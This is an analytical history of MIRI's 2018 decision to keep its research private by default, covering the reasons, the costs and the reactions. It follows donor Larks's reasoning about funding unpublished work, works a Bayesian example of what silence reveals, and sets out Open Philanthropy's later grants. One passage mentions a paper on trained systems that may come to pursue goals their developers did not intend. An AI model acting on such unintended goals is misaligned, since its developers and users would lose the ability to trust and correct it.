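The evidence came from closed retreats and closed research rooms MIRI had already tried. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they could think more freely there and that their brainstorming went on longer and ranged more widely. MIRI said it had "empirically observed" this, but it did not report how many people or retreats were involved, or compare the closed retreats with open ones. The participants knew the expected benefits of working in private, and many presumably already believed in them. A few days away from ordinary work with like-minded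 colleagues might help anyone think more freely, even at an open retreat. MIRI gave no example of a result that a closed room had produced and an open one would not have.

At first, asking researchers was probably the only way to find out whether they censored themselves, because only the person who drops an idea halfway knows about it. MIRI was also small enough that the experience of a few senior people covered a good part of the research it hoped to speed up. David Manheim, a LessWrong commenter, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid talking publicly about how to prevent certain threats in case they give somebody the idea. He agreed that having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses "imposes a real cost".

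Working in private, however, removes both the fear of helping someone build a dangerous system and the ordinary discomfort of being watched by people who may think the work foolish. Soares himself was struck by how much effort researchers put into imagining how their work will look to others. If this discomfort was the main obstacle, a mathematician working on something harmless would have found the retreats just as refreshing, so the retreats are weak evidence that fear of spreading dangerous ideas held researchers back.

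The reports also support a private stage in research more directly than they support the policy MIRI chose. Academics commonly discuss rough ideas with colleagues for months before writing anything for publication, and MIRI could have done the same and then published whatever passed a safety check. Soares would probably answer that researchers who expected their results to come out would start worrying again. That may be true, but the fact that people at a retreat speak more freely when nothing will leave the room doesn't show how they would speak if most of it would become public a year later.

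### The cost of explaining unfinished work

Apart from any danger in publishing, MIRI thought that writing up early results was a poor use of time, because it took researchers away from work they wanted to advance as fast as possible. MIRI pointed out that solitary or isolated people had often done the early work in a science, perhaps because they could develop a new way of seeing the subject without constantly translating it into other people's language. Start-up founders had likewise reported that working out of public view helped them focus. Soares did not consider this improvement in focus a major reason on its own for keeping results private.

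Soares was more definite that outsiders had little use for the results. Logical induction excited him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and now somebody could. He knew of no AI venue that would take a paper whose main message was that its authors used to be confused about something and were now a little less so. He apologised that the papers he wrote for academic publication therefore did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what he had been confused about.

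People who had read some of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why MIRI was doing the work, and Soares concluded that they had not been getting much out of the papers. He could also have concluded that they needed better explanations. "Embedded Agency", which MIRI had just finished publishing, was an attempt to explain agent foundations better, and MIRI now recommended it as the main introduction to that research.

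Soares also used the comparison with Faraday to argue that MIRI could wait. Most scientists can skip Faraday's journal and learn Maxwell's equations, so Faraday didn't need to press the journal on anyone. But by Soares's own account, Maxwell arrived at the equations by reading Faraday, so he could clarify the work only because he had access to it. A private programme has to find someone who can do this among its own staff. MIRI was trying to hire people who might fill that role, but it was choosing from the few who would join.

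Writing may also help the writer. Soares mentioned that the researchers became less confused as they wrote the logical induction paper. If that is typical, exposition is partly research, and MIRI would lose something by giving it up even if nobody outside ever read the result. MIRI could have written careful papers for internal use, but researchers have less need to spell out their assumptions to colleagues who already share them.

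Ben Pace, another LessWrong commenter, found the argument about focus convincing. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked alone from 1945 to 1948 and later credited those years with giving him confidence in his own way of doing mathematics. Grothendieck thought that many contemporaries who had seemed more brilliant went on to do beautiful work without questioning the framework they had inherited. His example shows that isolation can suit an exceptional researcher, but not how often it works, because histories of mathematics rarely mention people who worked alone for three years and produced nothing.

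### Keeping the option to publish later

MIRI wanted to keep its options open, since it could publish a private result later but couldn't take it back once published. It might later choose which findings to develop further, with the aim of differential technological development, which means trying to bring about protective technologies before dangerous ones. It could also choose an audience for each finding, releasing some to the general public and others only to private safety groups or to organisations it trusted to be careful and act for the common good. Soares accepted that the findings would eventually have to reach the outside world to affect how people built AI, and he expected MIRI to know more by then about where each one led.

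He also said that the later MIRI released a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely it was that someone else would have duplicated the work of finding it. Keeping a dangerous idea private also helps only until someone else discovers it independently.

The option to publish has value only if MIRI is likely to use it. To publish an old result, someone has to work out whether it is safe and write it up for people who know none of the background. That gets harder as researchers move on to other problems or leave, and MIRI had just decided to make exposition a low priority. Someone would probably still do this work for a major result with an obvious use, but it is less clear who would do it for a minor result or an instructive failure. Other researchers can learn from a failed approach, if only to avoid repeating it, but such work is easy to leave unpublished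 when the rule for publishing requires a specific safety benefit.

### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI listed five ways in which the policy would make its work harder, and expected the costs to be substantial.

| Expected cost | What MIRI expected to do about it |
|---|---|
| Fewer chances to attract new researchers and to try working with them before hiring | Work hard to make up for some of it |
| Slower progress by researchers elsewhere, who could no longer use MIRI's insights as they appeared | Not very worried at present |
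| Less scientific feedback from visitors, remote scholars and researchers elsewhere | Probably pay in full |
| More difficulty in raising money and other help, since prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting | Probably pay in full |
| The social costs and practical effort of keeping research private | Probably pay in full |

To make up for the first drawback, MIRI relied on meeting people in person. It had taken 6 interns and 30 summer fellows in 2018, and was starting a series of four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists. These let MIRI judge candidates without showing them the private research. But the candidates then had less to go on when deciding whether the research was worth joining, and the 2017 programme needed engineers who could easily find other work.

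MIRI was not very worried about the second drawback because it thought few outsiders wanted what it had to offer. But Soares called the loss of collaboration "a real cost and not worth dismissing" for those working on the same confusions, and he invited them to get in touch or consider joining MIRI.

Losing outside feedback may have been what harmed the research most. Careful colleagues could have caught errors like the gaps an outside reviewer found in "Asymptotic Convergence" in 2016. Colleagues have more trouble noticing that a whole approach rests on a bad assumption, since they usually joined because they found the approach promising. MIRI still expected the policy to bring "a significant net speed-up", but did not explain how it had weighed the lost feedback against the gain in speed.

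Public data exist on only one of the five drawbacks, the harm to fundraising. According to MIRI (2018), the fundraiser that opened on 26 November raised $946,981 from 345 donors, well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million. The year before, MIRI had reported raising more than two and a half times as much from 358 donors. In its *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI reported that the 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120, including matching funds, from more than 250 donors.

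This decline may have had causes other than secrecy. The 2017 total was unusual because it included large gifts from people who had made money in that year's cryptocurrency boom, and prices had collapsed by the end of 2018. The number of donors barely changed in the first year of the policy, which suggests that no large group left at once in protest. It fell further in the second year, when donors had also had longer to notice how little of the research they could read. These totals cannot separate the effect of the policy from donors' other reasons for giving less.

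### Why MIRI acted in 2018

MIRI said these drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier for most of its research. By 2018, it thought it could accept them, for two reasons.

Money was one factor. Funding still constrained MIRI somewhat, but less than before. Jack Clark (2018), in his newsletter *Import AI*, connected the decision to the millions of dollars MIRI had received from people who had profited from a rise in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. MIRI had passed many of its earlier fundraising goals and could now plan for the long term. It had savings and a commitment from Open Philanthropy until 2020, so it could stop explaining its work more easily than an organisation that has to win over new donors every year.

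MIRI also no longer saw outreach as its job. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers to discuss safety, and others took up the work of persuasion after that. By 2018 MIRI counted three other dedicated teams working on technical alignment problems, at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley. It believed that most research motivated by AGI safety, including technical work, was now at least partly meant to influence or enlarge the field, since many people chose problems to draw others in. MIRI named Christiano as someone who, like itself, was working directly on the core problems, and thought the field needed more people doing so.

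Soares also thought a small group was better suited to the work than a large field. Some confusions can be cleared up only after others, so adding people may not speed things up much. He also read the history of science as showing that such progress often came from small communities. Once the ideas were clear, they could spread quickly. His example was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he thought let a 14-year-old skip years of muddled argument about the risks of AI.

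MIRI took the growth of the field as a sign that the world could manage without its outreach, but that growth can also be an argument for publishing. When hardly anyone else worked on alignment, few people could have used MIRI's private results or found the mistakes in them. By 2018, teams at several leading institutions could do both.

### First reactions

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the decision as a break with the openness of computer science, where researchers routinely post their papers online for anyone to read. Others had begun to discuss how to handle research that people might misuse, but MIRI's decision was the "most extreme reaction" Axios had seen.

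Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director, was sympathetic to MIRI's decision. He wrote in his newsletter that many AI researchers were privately considering whether some research should stay private, partly because people can use a technique for purposes its inventor never intended. He told Axios that it was useful for one organisation to try it, if only because the rest of the community could then learn from the consequences. Learning from them would depend on MIRI reporting how the experiment went, since outsiders could see harm to recruitment and fundraising more easily than they could see whether privacy sped up the research.

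Clark also saw a parallel in OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which predicted that safety and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less. But the charter also predicted that sharing safety research would become more important. OpenAI planned to withhold work that might be dangerous and keep sharing work that made AI safer. MIRI doubted that one could tell the two kinds of work apart in advance, so it was withholding safety research as well.

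Most comments under Bensinger's post on LessWrong were friendly, and even the commenters who objected tended to understand MIRI's reasons. Pace thought the policy made sense for an organisation interested only in research progress, but called it "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field of alignment research. MIRI had just explained that it no longer aimed to do either, so it would have accepted much of this.

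MIRI had listed the difficulty of attracting researchers as a drawback of keeping results private, but Donald Hobson was also concerned about how future researchers would learn. He thought AGI was probably far enough away that many of the people who would make the important discoveries were not yet researchers. A bright student who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now, both to find out whether they were capable of it and to start thinking along the right lines. Hobson suggested that MIRI post material once it understood an area well enough to be confident that it was safe. If formal papers took too long, dedicated readers would still make use of "any rough scraps". Students could learn agent foundations from Garrabrant's exercises and the "Embedded Agency" posts, but they had nothing comparable for the 2017 programme.

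A commenter called TurnTrout planned to write a dissertation on how to limit an AI system's effects on its surroundings. He thought it would be frustrating to spend years rediscovering things that MIRI already knew about some new method of optimisation. He understood the reasons for the policy and thought it might be beneficial, but he had no way to find out which problems MIRI had already solved.

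No one from MIRI answered these objections in the thread. John Maxwell, who had also questioned MIRI's use of the word "optimization", offered an argument that could partly answer TurnTrout's. He cited a NASA practice in which three independent teams each write software to the same specification. The spacecraft runs all three programs and, if they disagree, uses the majority result, because separate teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. Alignment teams working separately might likewise avoid sharing a fatal error, which would make some duplication worthwhile. But the NASA method works because the three programs are brought together at the end. Maxwell thought alignment researchers would similarly have to be willing to merge their approaches or pick the best one, which he called "a big if". They could not do either with an approach that MIRI had not released.

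## What a donor can conclude from research that cannot be read

Donors also had to decide about work they had not seen. Larks, the pseudonymous donor who reviewed the AI safety field every December, gave the fullest account of how a donor did this. His 2018 review came out about a month after MIRI announced its policy, which he found "very awkward to deal with".

Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, had friends on its staff and had donated for many years. He also acknowledged that MIRI had been generous with its time in trying to help him understand its work. A year earlier he had believed that MIRI would do secret research largely in addition to its existing programmes, but now he thought that all of them would become essentially secret. He overstated the change, since MIRI went on publishing some work on agent foundations. For 2018, though,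 he found little to review beyond "Embedded Agency", an illustrated explanation of some results on logical induction, and two pieces in which Yudkowsky defended MIRI's approach or criticised an alternative.

### Paying for secrets

Larks thought openness was clearly the best policy for a lot of safety research, but that researchers should probably not publish information hazards (true findings whose spread could cause harm) or safety work that might also make AI systems more powerful. But when researchers don't publish, a funder cannot tell people doing valuable secret work from people who are "just slacking off".

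Charlatans can take advantage of donors who fund anyone claiming that their work is very important and has to be secret. But refusing to fund secret work gives researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous findings, and Larks did not want to put anyone under that pressure. He also thought that if making AI safe required secret research, somebody would have to do it, and it was not clear that anyone was much better placed than MIRI.

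The pressure to publish depends on how badly the researchers need the money. According to Larks, MIRI had about a year and a half of expenses in reserve, so one small donor's refusal would not have forced it to publish. If donors generally refused to pay for secret work, the pressure would be greater, especially on a new group with no savings. A general willingness to fund such work would be risky even if everyone at MIRI was honest, because other groups would learn that they could raise money without showing results.

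Larks thought new organisations should get most of their money from people who know them closely. As they mature and outsiders can verify their quality more easily, they can raise money from a larger pool of less expert donors, much as a start-up eventually sells shares to the public. On this view the policy moved MIRI backwards, because a stranger could now learn only about as much about the 18-year-old organisation's main programme as about a start-up's. Larks also worried that charities with large reserves in general can drift from their purpose once they no longer need to convince donors.

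### Why a group might publish nothing

MIRI said it withheld its research because the findings might be dangerous and because its researchers thought better in private. Larks agreed that without secrecy careful researchers might avoid risky topics altogether, and he thought MIRI was in exactly the sort of situation where one would expect extreme secrecy to be necessary.

He also listed some simpler explanations. MIRI might have failed to produce anything publishable. Its staff might enjoy fooling themselves into thinking they had exciting secrets. Or they might be doing something bad and not want to get caught. He did not accuse MIRI of any of these, but he argued that a donor would see the same thing in every case.

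Only the last of these requires bad intentions. A group can fail while sincerely believing that it is about to succeed, or sincerely overrate how dangerous its ideas are. In his 2019 review, Larks thought the evident intelligence of MIRI's researchers suggested that they at least believed their work was important, but he added that history has many examples of talented, reclusive teams who spent years on something pointless. A donor who is confident that MIRI's staff are honest can therefore dismiss the last explanation but not the other two.

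Larks also complained that by hiding its best work, MIRI might make the whole field look unproductive and put off new researchers. One LessWrong commenter was amused that he worried in one paragraph that MIRI had no good research and in the next that it was hiding the field's best. Someone who does not know which is true can consistently have both worries, because donors waste their money if the research is poor, and other researchers lose the use of it if it is good.

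Larks also knew of a case from 2010 in which MIRI decided not to publish something for similar reasons. As far as he knew, nobody had ever released it, and he thought people might have forgotten about it. The case shows that MIRI did not invent its caution as an excuse in 2018. It also suggests that a result held back for later may never come out.

### A worked example

An invented example, whose numbers do not describe MIRI, shows how much a donor can learn from silence. Suppose a donor considers 1,000 research groups that look alike from outside and believes that 300 of them are productive, which gives each group a 0.3 probability of being productive. In a given year, a productive group that publishes normally has a 0.6 probability of producing a strong paper, and an unproductive group has a 0.1 probability.

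If one of the groups publishes nothing for a year, the estimated probability that it is productive falls from 0.3 to 0.16. Of the 300 productive groups, 120 would publish nothing in a year, as would 630 of the 700 unproductive ones, so 120 of the 750 silent groups are productive. If the group had published a strong paper, the estimate would have risen to 0.72, because 180 productive groups and only 70 unproductive ones would have done so.

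Suppose instead that all the groups keep their results private unless they have a special reason to release them. The probability of a strong paper drops to 0.05 for a productive group and 0.02 for an unproductive one. After a silent year, 285 productive and 686 unproductive groups remain, and the estimate is about 0.29, so the donor has learned almost nothing. Under this policy, it would take about 26 silent years to lower the estimate as far as one silent year does without it.

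A group chooses whether to adopt the policy, and that choice is also evidence, which the example has so far left out. If unproductive groups are twice as likely to adopt it, perhaps because they have less to show, adoption lowers the estimate from 0.3 to about 0.18. If productive groups are instead twice as likely to adopt it, perhaps because they are the ones with dangerous findings, the estimate rises to about 0.46.

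| What the donor observes | Estimate that the group is productive |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 |
| Silent year, normal publication | 0.16 |
| Strong paper, normal publication | 0.72 |
| Silent year, private by default | 0.29 |
| Strong paper, private by default | 0.52 |
| Adoption of the policy, if unproductive groups are twice as likely to adopt it | 0.18 |
| Adoption of the policy, if productive groups are twice as likely to adopt it | 0.46 |

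MIRI's silence after 2018 is therefore not strong evidence of failure, because MIRI had said in advance that it would be silent. But the policy does harm donors. Without it, a quarter of these groups would publish a strong paper each year and give donors a good reason to back them. Under the policy, about 3 in 100 would. Donors then have to rely on their prior (the estimate they held before the policy began) and on evidence other than papers.

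A donor can also have good reason to give elsewhere without suspecting the silent group of anything. A group that has just published a strong paper has a 0.72 chance of success, and the silent group has a 0.29 chance. The silent group is the better choice only if its success would be worth more than about two and a half times as much as the other's. Some of MIRI's supporters believed something like this because they thought hardly anyone else was working on the core of the problem.

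### How much papers had told donors before

The example assumes that a strong paper is six times as likely to come from a productive group as from an unproductive one. That ratio may be too high for papers on alignment, since Open Philanthropy's reviewers disagreed about the value of MIRI's results even after studying the proofs. If an unproductive group had a probability of 0.3, rather than 0.1, of writing a paper that impressed outsiders, a strong paper would raise the estimate only to 0.46, and a silent year would lower it to about 0.20. Donors would then have lost less information when MIRI stopped publishing.

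A commenter on Larks's 2019 review made much the same argument from experience. He said most of academia and industry had taken no interest in MIRI's work when it was open. A few people, such as Paul Christiano and the independent thinker Wei Dai, had engaged with it, but mainly to say that they did not see why it would succeed. The commenter thought it unlikely that they would have proved the private work was bound to fail if it had been published, so he believed little checking was lost by keeping it private. He had also found most of MIRI's papers confusing, and only understood their purpose after reading "Embedded Agency".

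Another commenter objected that Open Philanthropy had evaluated the research and made a substantial grant because of the logical induction paper. This is the best counterexample, because the 2017 grant depended largely on one outside researcher's opinion of the paper. Most small donors may have learned little directly from MIRI's papers, but a qualified outsider could read them and change a funder's mind, which isn't possible with unpublished papers.

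### The evidence that remained

A donor could still judge MIRI's decision to adopt the policy. The commenter who doubted that much checking had been lost also pointed out that MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, its best result. So MIRI was already cautious about publishing when it had good results. MIRI also expected the policy to hurt its fundraising, which a group that only wanted to hide its failures from donors would presumably have tried to avoid. Both points count against the idea that MIRI adopted the policy because it was unproductive, but they don't show that its private ideas were any good.

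A donor could also read what MIRI still published. In 2019 Larks called *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper by Evan Hubinger and others, excellent. It analyses the worry that a trained system may come to pursue a goal its developers did not intend, which MIRI had also raised about gradient descent. Larks also reviewed a paper by Vanessa Kosoy, whose unfinished draft Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read in 2016. Her paper presents a learning algorithm in which a human adviser keeps the system from taking irreversibly bad actions. These papers were good evidence that MIRI could find and support capable researchers, but weak evidence about the 2017 programme, because other people had written them using different methods.

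Some of the public evidence was less favourable to MIRI. Two academic philosophers criticised functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, in analyses that Larks covered in the same review. He thought most of their criticisms were mistaken, but that they had shown convincingly that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they were criticising. He also thought secrecy had probably worsened the researchers' isolation from academia. MIRI suggested that he mention a decision theory paper recently accepted by *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the subject. That paper had at least passed review by specialists, which was not possible for the private research.

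MIRI's own account of its progress was harder to use. In its write-up for 2019, MIRI suggested that progress had been slower than expected. Larks gave this little weight because he thought organisations' claims about how well they were doing differed mostly because some were more optimistic or keener to sell themselves, and only slightly because some were actually doing better. A commenter replied that a somewhat negative report was at least not an obvious attempt to win over donors. The commenter thought MIRI held itself to high standards of literal truthfulness, and said that without such reports he would fear hearing years later that MIRI had long known the research was doomed.

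Larks's rule works better for comparing organisations than for following one of them over time. A cautious group and a boastful one may describe the same results differently, but donors learn something when a usually confident group admits to a bad year. Bad news also tends to cost a charity money, so it has little reason to invent any. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) later acknowledged "limited progress" in the 2017 programme, so donors had been right to take the earlier warning seriously. Such a report can still include only what the researchers have noticed, and if they are fooling themselves, as one of Larks's explanations suggests, it will be wrong even though they wrote it honestly.

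### The safeguards Larks considered

In 2018 Larks suggested three ways donors might support secret research without relying on its results. One was for the researchers to be "impeccably deontologically moral people, whose moral code you understand and trust". Deontology is the view that some acts, such as lying, are wrong even when they would lead to a better outcome. Larks didn't explain why he wanted such people, but a likely reason is that someone who judges acts only by their results might mislead donors if they thought it would help save humanity. Larks did not think MIRI met this standard. He added that many other organisations didn't either, and that he was singling out MIRI only for readers who had held it to a higher standard than the others.

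Honest researchers would not defraud donors, but they could still waste years on a bad idea. A donor would also need some reason to believe that the team could tell when it was failing.

Larks's next suggestion, which dealt with that problem better, was that major donors could become insiders, read the secret work and confirm that it was worth supporting. The organisation could then use their endorsement to raise money from small donors, or decide to do without small donors. Larks saw no sign that MIRI was doing this, but joked that if it was, its success in hiding the fact from him was perhaps reassuring.

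Approval from large donors who have seen the research is limited evidence, because they usually liked the organisation beforehand and may not have the training to judge technical work. It is stronger evidence if they have sometimes withheld their approval. A small donor would want to know what these donors had read and whether any of them had changed their minds.

Finally, Larks wondered whether donors could rely on MIRI's employees to leak any wrongdoing without leaking the dangerous findings. Such leaks could expose people who knew they were doing something bad, but they would do little to reveal research that was making no progress. Colleagues may all believe the research is going well, and an employee who loses faith in a project is more likely to leave than to denounce it. In his 2019 review, Larks briefly recapped the argument but repeated only the suggestion about trustworthy researchers,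 again saying that MIRI did not qualify.

### Where Larks gave his money

Larks had donated to MIRI for many years because he considered its work groundbreaking and hard for anyone else to replace. He stopped in 2018, writing that he could not "in good faith" donate that year "given their lack of disclosure". He also noted that MIRI already had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organisation he covered, except perhaps one.

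He gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, whose research had impressed him with its quality and volume. He also gave again to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that studies several kinds of global disaster and had produced a lot on very little money. He planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done, with no application or other requirement. Paying for finished work removes the risk of funding work that never appears, but Larks could only do this for research he could read.

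A year later Larks again declined to fund MIRI, in almost the same words. He donated to CHAI and GCRI again and planned to add Ought, a San Francisco group that studied how to break hard questions into parts that people can check more easily. He also planned to give to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers choose who receives its grants. He estimated how long each organisation could last by dividing its cash and pledged funding by its planned spending for 2020.

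| Organisation | Spent in 2019 | Planned for 2020 | Years of funding in hand | Larks's decision in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $6,000,000 | $6,800,000 | 1.4 | No |
| CHAI | $2,000,000 | $2,150,000 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Ought | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 | 0.7 | Yes |
| GCRI | $250,000 | $250,000 | 1.2 | Yes |

CHAI had enough money to last longer than MIRI, so urgency alone doesn't explain these choices. Larks noticed CHAI's longer runway, but said there were few opportunities to fund technical safety work at all. MIRI would have been another if he had been able to judge it.

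Larks also considered GCRI, which had intended to expand in 2019 but produced less. GCRI said this was partly because some papers were due to appear soon. Larks gave anyway in case the timing was to blame, and said he would want to see more the following year. He was willing to accept an innocent explanation for a thin year when the next year's papers would show whether it was true, but he could not check MIRI's undisclosed research this way.

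A researcher whose work MIRI funded thought Larks was too strict. The researcher wrote that it was fair to judge an organisation only by its public output, but that keeping some work secret should not disqualify it. Donors could treat private research like management costs, which they would prefer not to pay for, and judge the organisation by how much good its whole budget does. This answers anyone who would reject MIRI on principle, but it does not obviously help MIRI, which spent three times as much as CHAI in 2019 and published less. A donor who counted the private research as worth nothing would probably still have given to CHAI, and one who counted it as worth something would again have had to guess how much.

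Larks kept comparing output with budgets in 2020 and 2021. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised him for drawing conclusions about where individual donors might give, and called this much harder than summarising the year's research. In the 2020 review he complained that the Long-Term Future Fund had made some grants to large organisations. Many donors used the fund to reach small projects they could not find themselves, and he thought they would have to regard the grants to large organisations as a mild "tax". A donor who lets a fund choose the recipients does not have to judge secret research, but may still end up funding it.

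By 2021 Larks had many conflicts of interest, and another ethical obligation kept him from disclosing all of them. He told readers to assume that he might have a conflict over any organisation in the review. They therefore had to take part of his judgement on trust, though they could still check what he wrote about each paper.

A reader of the 2021 review also asked why two years of reviews had left out infra-Bayesianism, an extension of probability theory by Kosoy and Alex Appel. In 2020, MIRI had named it one of the two most interesting pieces of research it had written up publicly that year. Larks agreed that it seemed connected with MIRI and said he might add it if he had time. So even the most diligent of MIRI's outside readers could miss work it had published. Larks later said the reviews had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear to him how many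 people they helped.

### Later proposals

In a September 2020 LessWrong post, Kosoy called for a shared policy on information hazards in AI research, to help researchers decide which results to publish and what to do with the rest. Without one, researchers working alone would have to settle these questions themselves. A shared policy would also have helped donors, who could have asked whether MIRI's practice was stricter than the rules other careful researchers followed, and why.

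Conjecture, an alignment company in London, published its own policy in 2022, which sorted projects into public, private and secret, with different rules for who could learn about each. MIRI's 2018 announcement was much vaguer. A donor can ask a company with written rules whether it follows them. But a company can follow its rules and still have nothing worth keeping secret, so a written policy is better evidence of how carefully it handles information than of the quality of its research.

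A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum later suggested a more modest disclosure, in which MIRI would list its outputs and budgets for the past several years. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, it could still describe the others and give their costs. A donor would then know how much of the money went to work that nobody outside could see. This would not show whether that work was any good, but it would take little effort and probably reveal nothing dangerous.

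Confidential review comes closer to telling donors what they need to know. An outsider promises not to share the private research, reads it and reports only a verdict. MIRI and Open Philanthropy had already done this once, when Christiano and Dewey assessed logical induction before its release. In the invented example, if the outsider's verdict were as reliable as a strong paper, the donor could again use the estimates of 0.72 and 0.16 instead of 0.29, and the research would stay private.

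A suitable reader would have been hard to find. Few people had the background to judge MIRI's work, and many of those who did either worked closely with MIRI or were employed by AI companies, where a dangerous insight could do the most harm. The reviewers in 2016 had also disagreed with one another, so a donor would want more than one reader, and each additional reader makes a leak more likely. MIRI would have had to spend time explaining unfinished ideas, which the policy was partly meant to avoid. A review every two or three years by two people whom both sides accepted would have kept these problems fairly small. It would also have given donors an opinion on the research from somebody who had not chosen to work on it, which honest staff and written rules could not provide.

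AI companies have since promised something similar for their own work. In September 2026, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same.

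## The institutional grants of 2019 and 2020

Larks stopped giving to MIRI after it announced its policy, but Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest institutional funder, gave more. It awarded MIRI $2,112,500 in February 2019, three months after the announcement, and $7,703,750 a year later. It published no new review of MIRI's research with either grant. A committee decided the amounts, using a procedure Open Philanthropy had just introduced.

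### How the committee worked

Open Philanthropy was a major funder of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. As these organisations grew, Open Philanthropy's staff found it hard to decide on the right grant for each. For several of the largest, it stopped relying on a single programme officer's recommendation and set up a small committee of its staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations.

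Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the grantmaking procedure. Committee members read materials submitted by the organisations, then met to discuss the grantees, including each one's room for more funding (how much more money it could use well). Each member voted on how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees and could vote to save part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the votes to set the size of each grant.

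Suppose five members vote to give a grantee $1 million, $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $8 million. The grant would be the average, $3 million, which is more than three of the five wanted to give. If the member who voted for $8 million had voted for $1 million instead, the grant would have been $1.6 million.

Open Philanthropy preferred the committee's method to a majority vote or a consensus because it left room for individual judgement. It called its approach to giving hits-based, which means accepting many failures for an occasional very large success. Its 2017 grant to MIRI had already depended heavily on one researcher's enthusiasm for logical induction. Under the committee, a single enthusiast could increase the size of a grant without persuading anyone else.

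Open Philanthropy also hoped that involving more people would make its decisions less idiosyncratic. This works best when the members know different things and can notice what others have missed. If none of them had read MIRI's private research, they all lacked the same information, and averaging their votes could not supply it.

### The grants to MIRI

The $2,112,500 was part of the committee's first round of grants and covered two years, as MIRI (2019) told its supporters. It added to the 2017 grant, which had one payment of $1.25 million still to come. Open Philanthropy had paid MIRI $1.4 million in 2018, including $150,000 for a project to retrain people for work on AI safety. With the new grant, its payments for 2019 rose to about $2.31 million. That November, Open Philanthropy added $540,000, bringing the grant to $2,652,500. Its page for the grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*,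 records the increase but gives no reason.

The 2020 grant also ran for two years and was the largest MIRI had received. MIRI (2020) announced it in April, but Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the award to February. Good Ventures provided $6,243,750. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, who had partnered with Open Philanthropy to support its work on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy later decided not to pursue the partnership. Other funders, whom MIRI did not name, supplied the money instead, and MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) confirms that the grant stayed the same size.

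Together with the last payment from the 2019 grant, the 2020 grant gave MIRI $4.38 million a year for two years, which MIRI expected to cover roughly 60% of its budget. This was about three times Open Philanthropy's annual funding in 2018, but MIRI's spending had also about doubled. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and that aim alone would have required about $3.7 million a year by 2020. The larger grant therefore doesn't show that Open Philanthropy had become much more confident in the research.

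### What Open Philanthropy said about its reasons

According to the page for the 2019 grant, MIRI planned to spend the money on alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops for computer scientists and internships. Open Philanthropy explained the grant only by writing that it saw "the basic pros and cons" much as it had in past write-ups, and that the committee's combined judgements had determined the amount. The page for the much larger 2020 grant repeats this explanation almost word for word and omits the list of activities. Committee members did not write either page, but they and MIRI staff reviewed both before publication. Neither page mentions that MIRI by then kept most of its results private.

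The reference led back to the write-ups of the 2016 and 2017 grants, which both covered research that outsiders could read. By 2019 MIRI was hiring mostly for the 2017 programme, which those write-ups barely covered.

Some of the earlier reasons for supporting MIRI still applied. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had valued MIRI for drawing people into the field, and MIRI now ran workshops that outsiders could attend. It held eight for computer scientists in 2019 and planned ten for 2020, and it reported that the workshops had led to hires at other AI safety organisations as well as its own (MIRI 2019). A committee member who doubted the private research could have voted for a large grant because of the workshops. But these were general support grants, so the money would still have helped pay for that research.

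It is not publicly known whether any committee member or adviser saw MIRI's private work. Open Philanthropy did not list the members or describe what MIRI submitted. The members might have read a confidential account of the research or talked to the researchers, or they might equally have had little more than the public posts.

If several members had read the private research before voting for $7.7 million, their votes would be evidence about its quality. If none had, the grant mainly shows that people who already thought well of MIRI still did. Because an average vote comes with no explanation, even a donor who knew the members could not have told whether the research, the workshops or the people had impressed them.

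Open Philanthropy acknowledged that some of its grants should carry little weight with other donors. By September 2019, five months before it awarded MIRI's largest grant, it had written on the committee's page that it was not providing the accountability, oversight and vetting it ideally wanted to, even though it supplied so much of these grantees' funding. It had found it particularly hard to understand each grantee's strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough. It also believed that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had been more thorough than they were.

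These admissions were about the grantees as a group, but MIRI was probably one of the harder ones to assess, since its main research was private and Open Philanthropy had struggled to evaluate even its published papers. Donors who remembered the unusually thorough 2016 investigation could easily have assumed that a grant 15 times as large had received similar scrutiny.

Open Philanthropy hoped the committee would increase accountability, because more people would be following each organisation. It never published an assessment of whether this worked in MIRI's case. It ended the committee in February 2022 and gave the work to two of its own teams.

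### Jaan Tallinn's grants

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports work on threats to humanity's survival, gave MIRI $600,000 in 2019. MIRI expected the same amount in 2020 and included it when estimating its reserves, but received $300,000. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype developer who had also provided the initial funding for Edward Kmett's position, funded BERI's grants to charities. By then BERI was planning to hand its grantmaking over to other groups, and Tallinn continued giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

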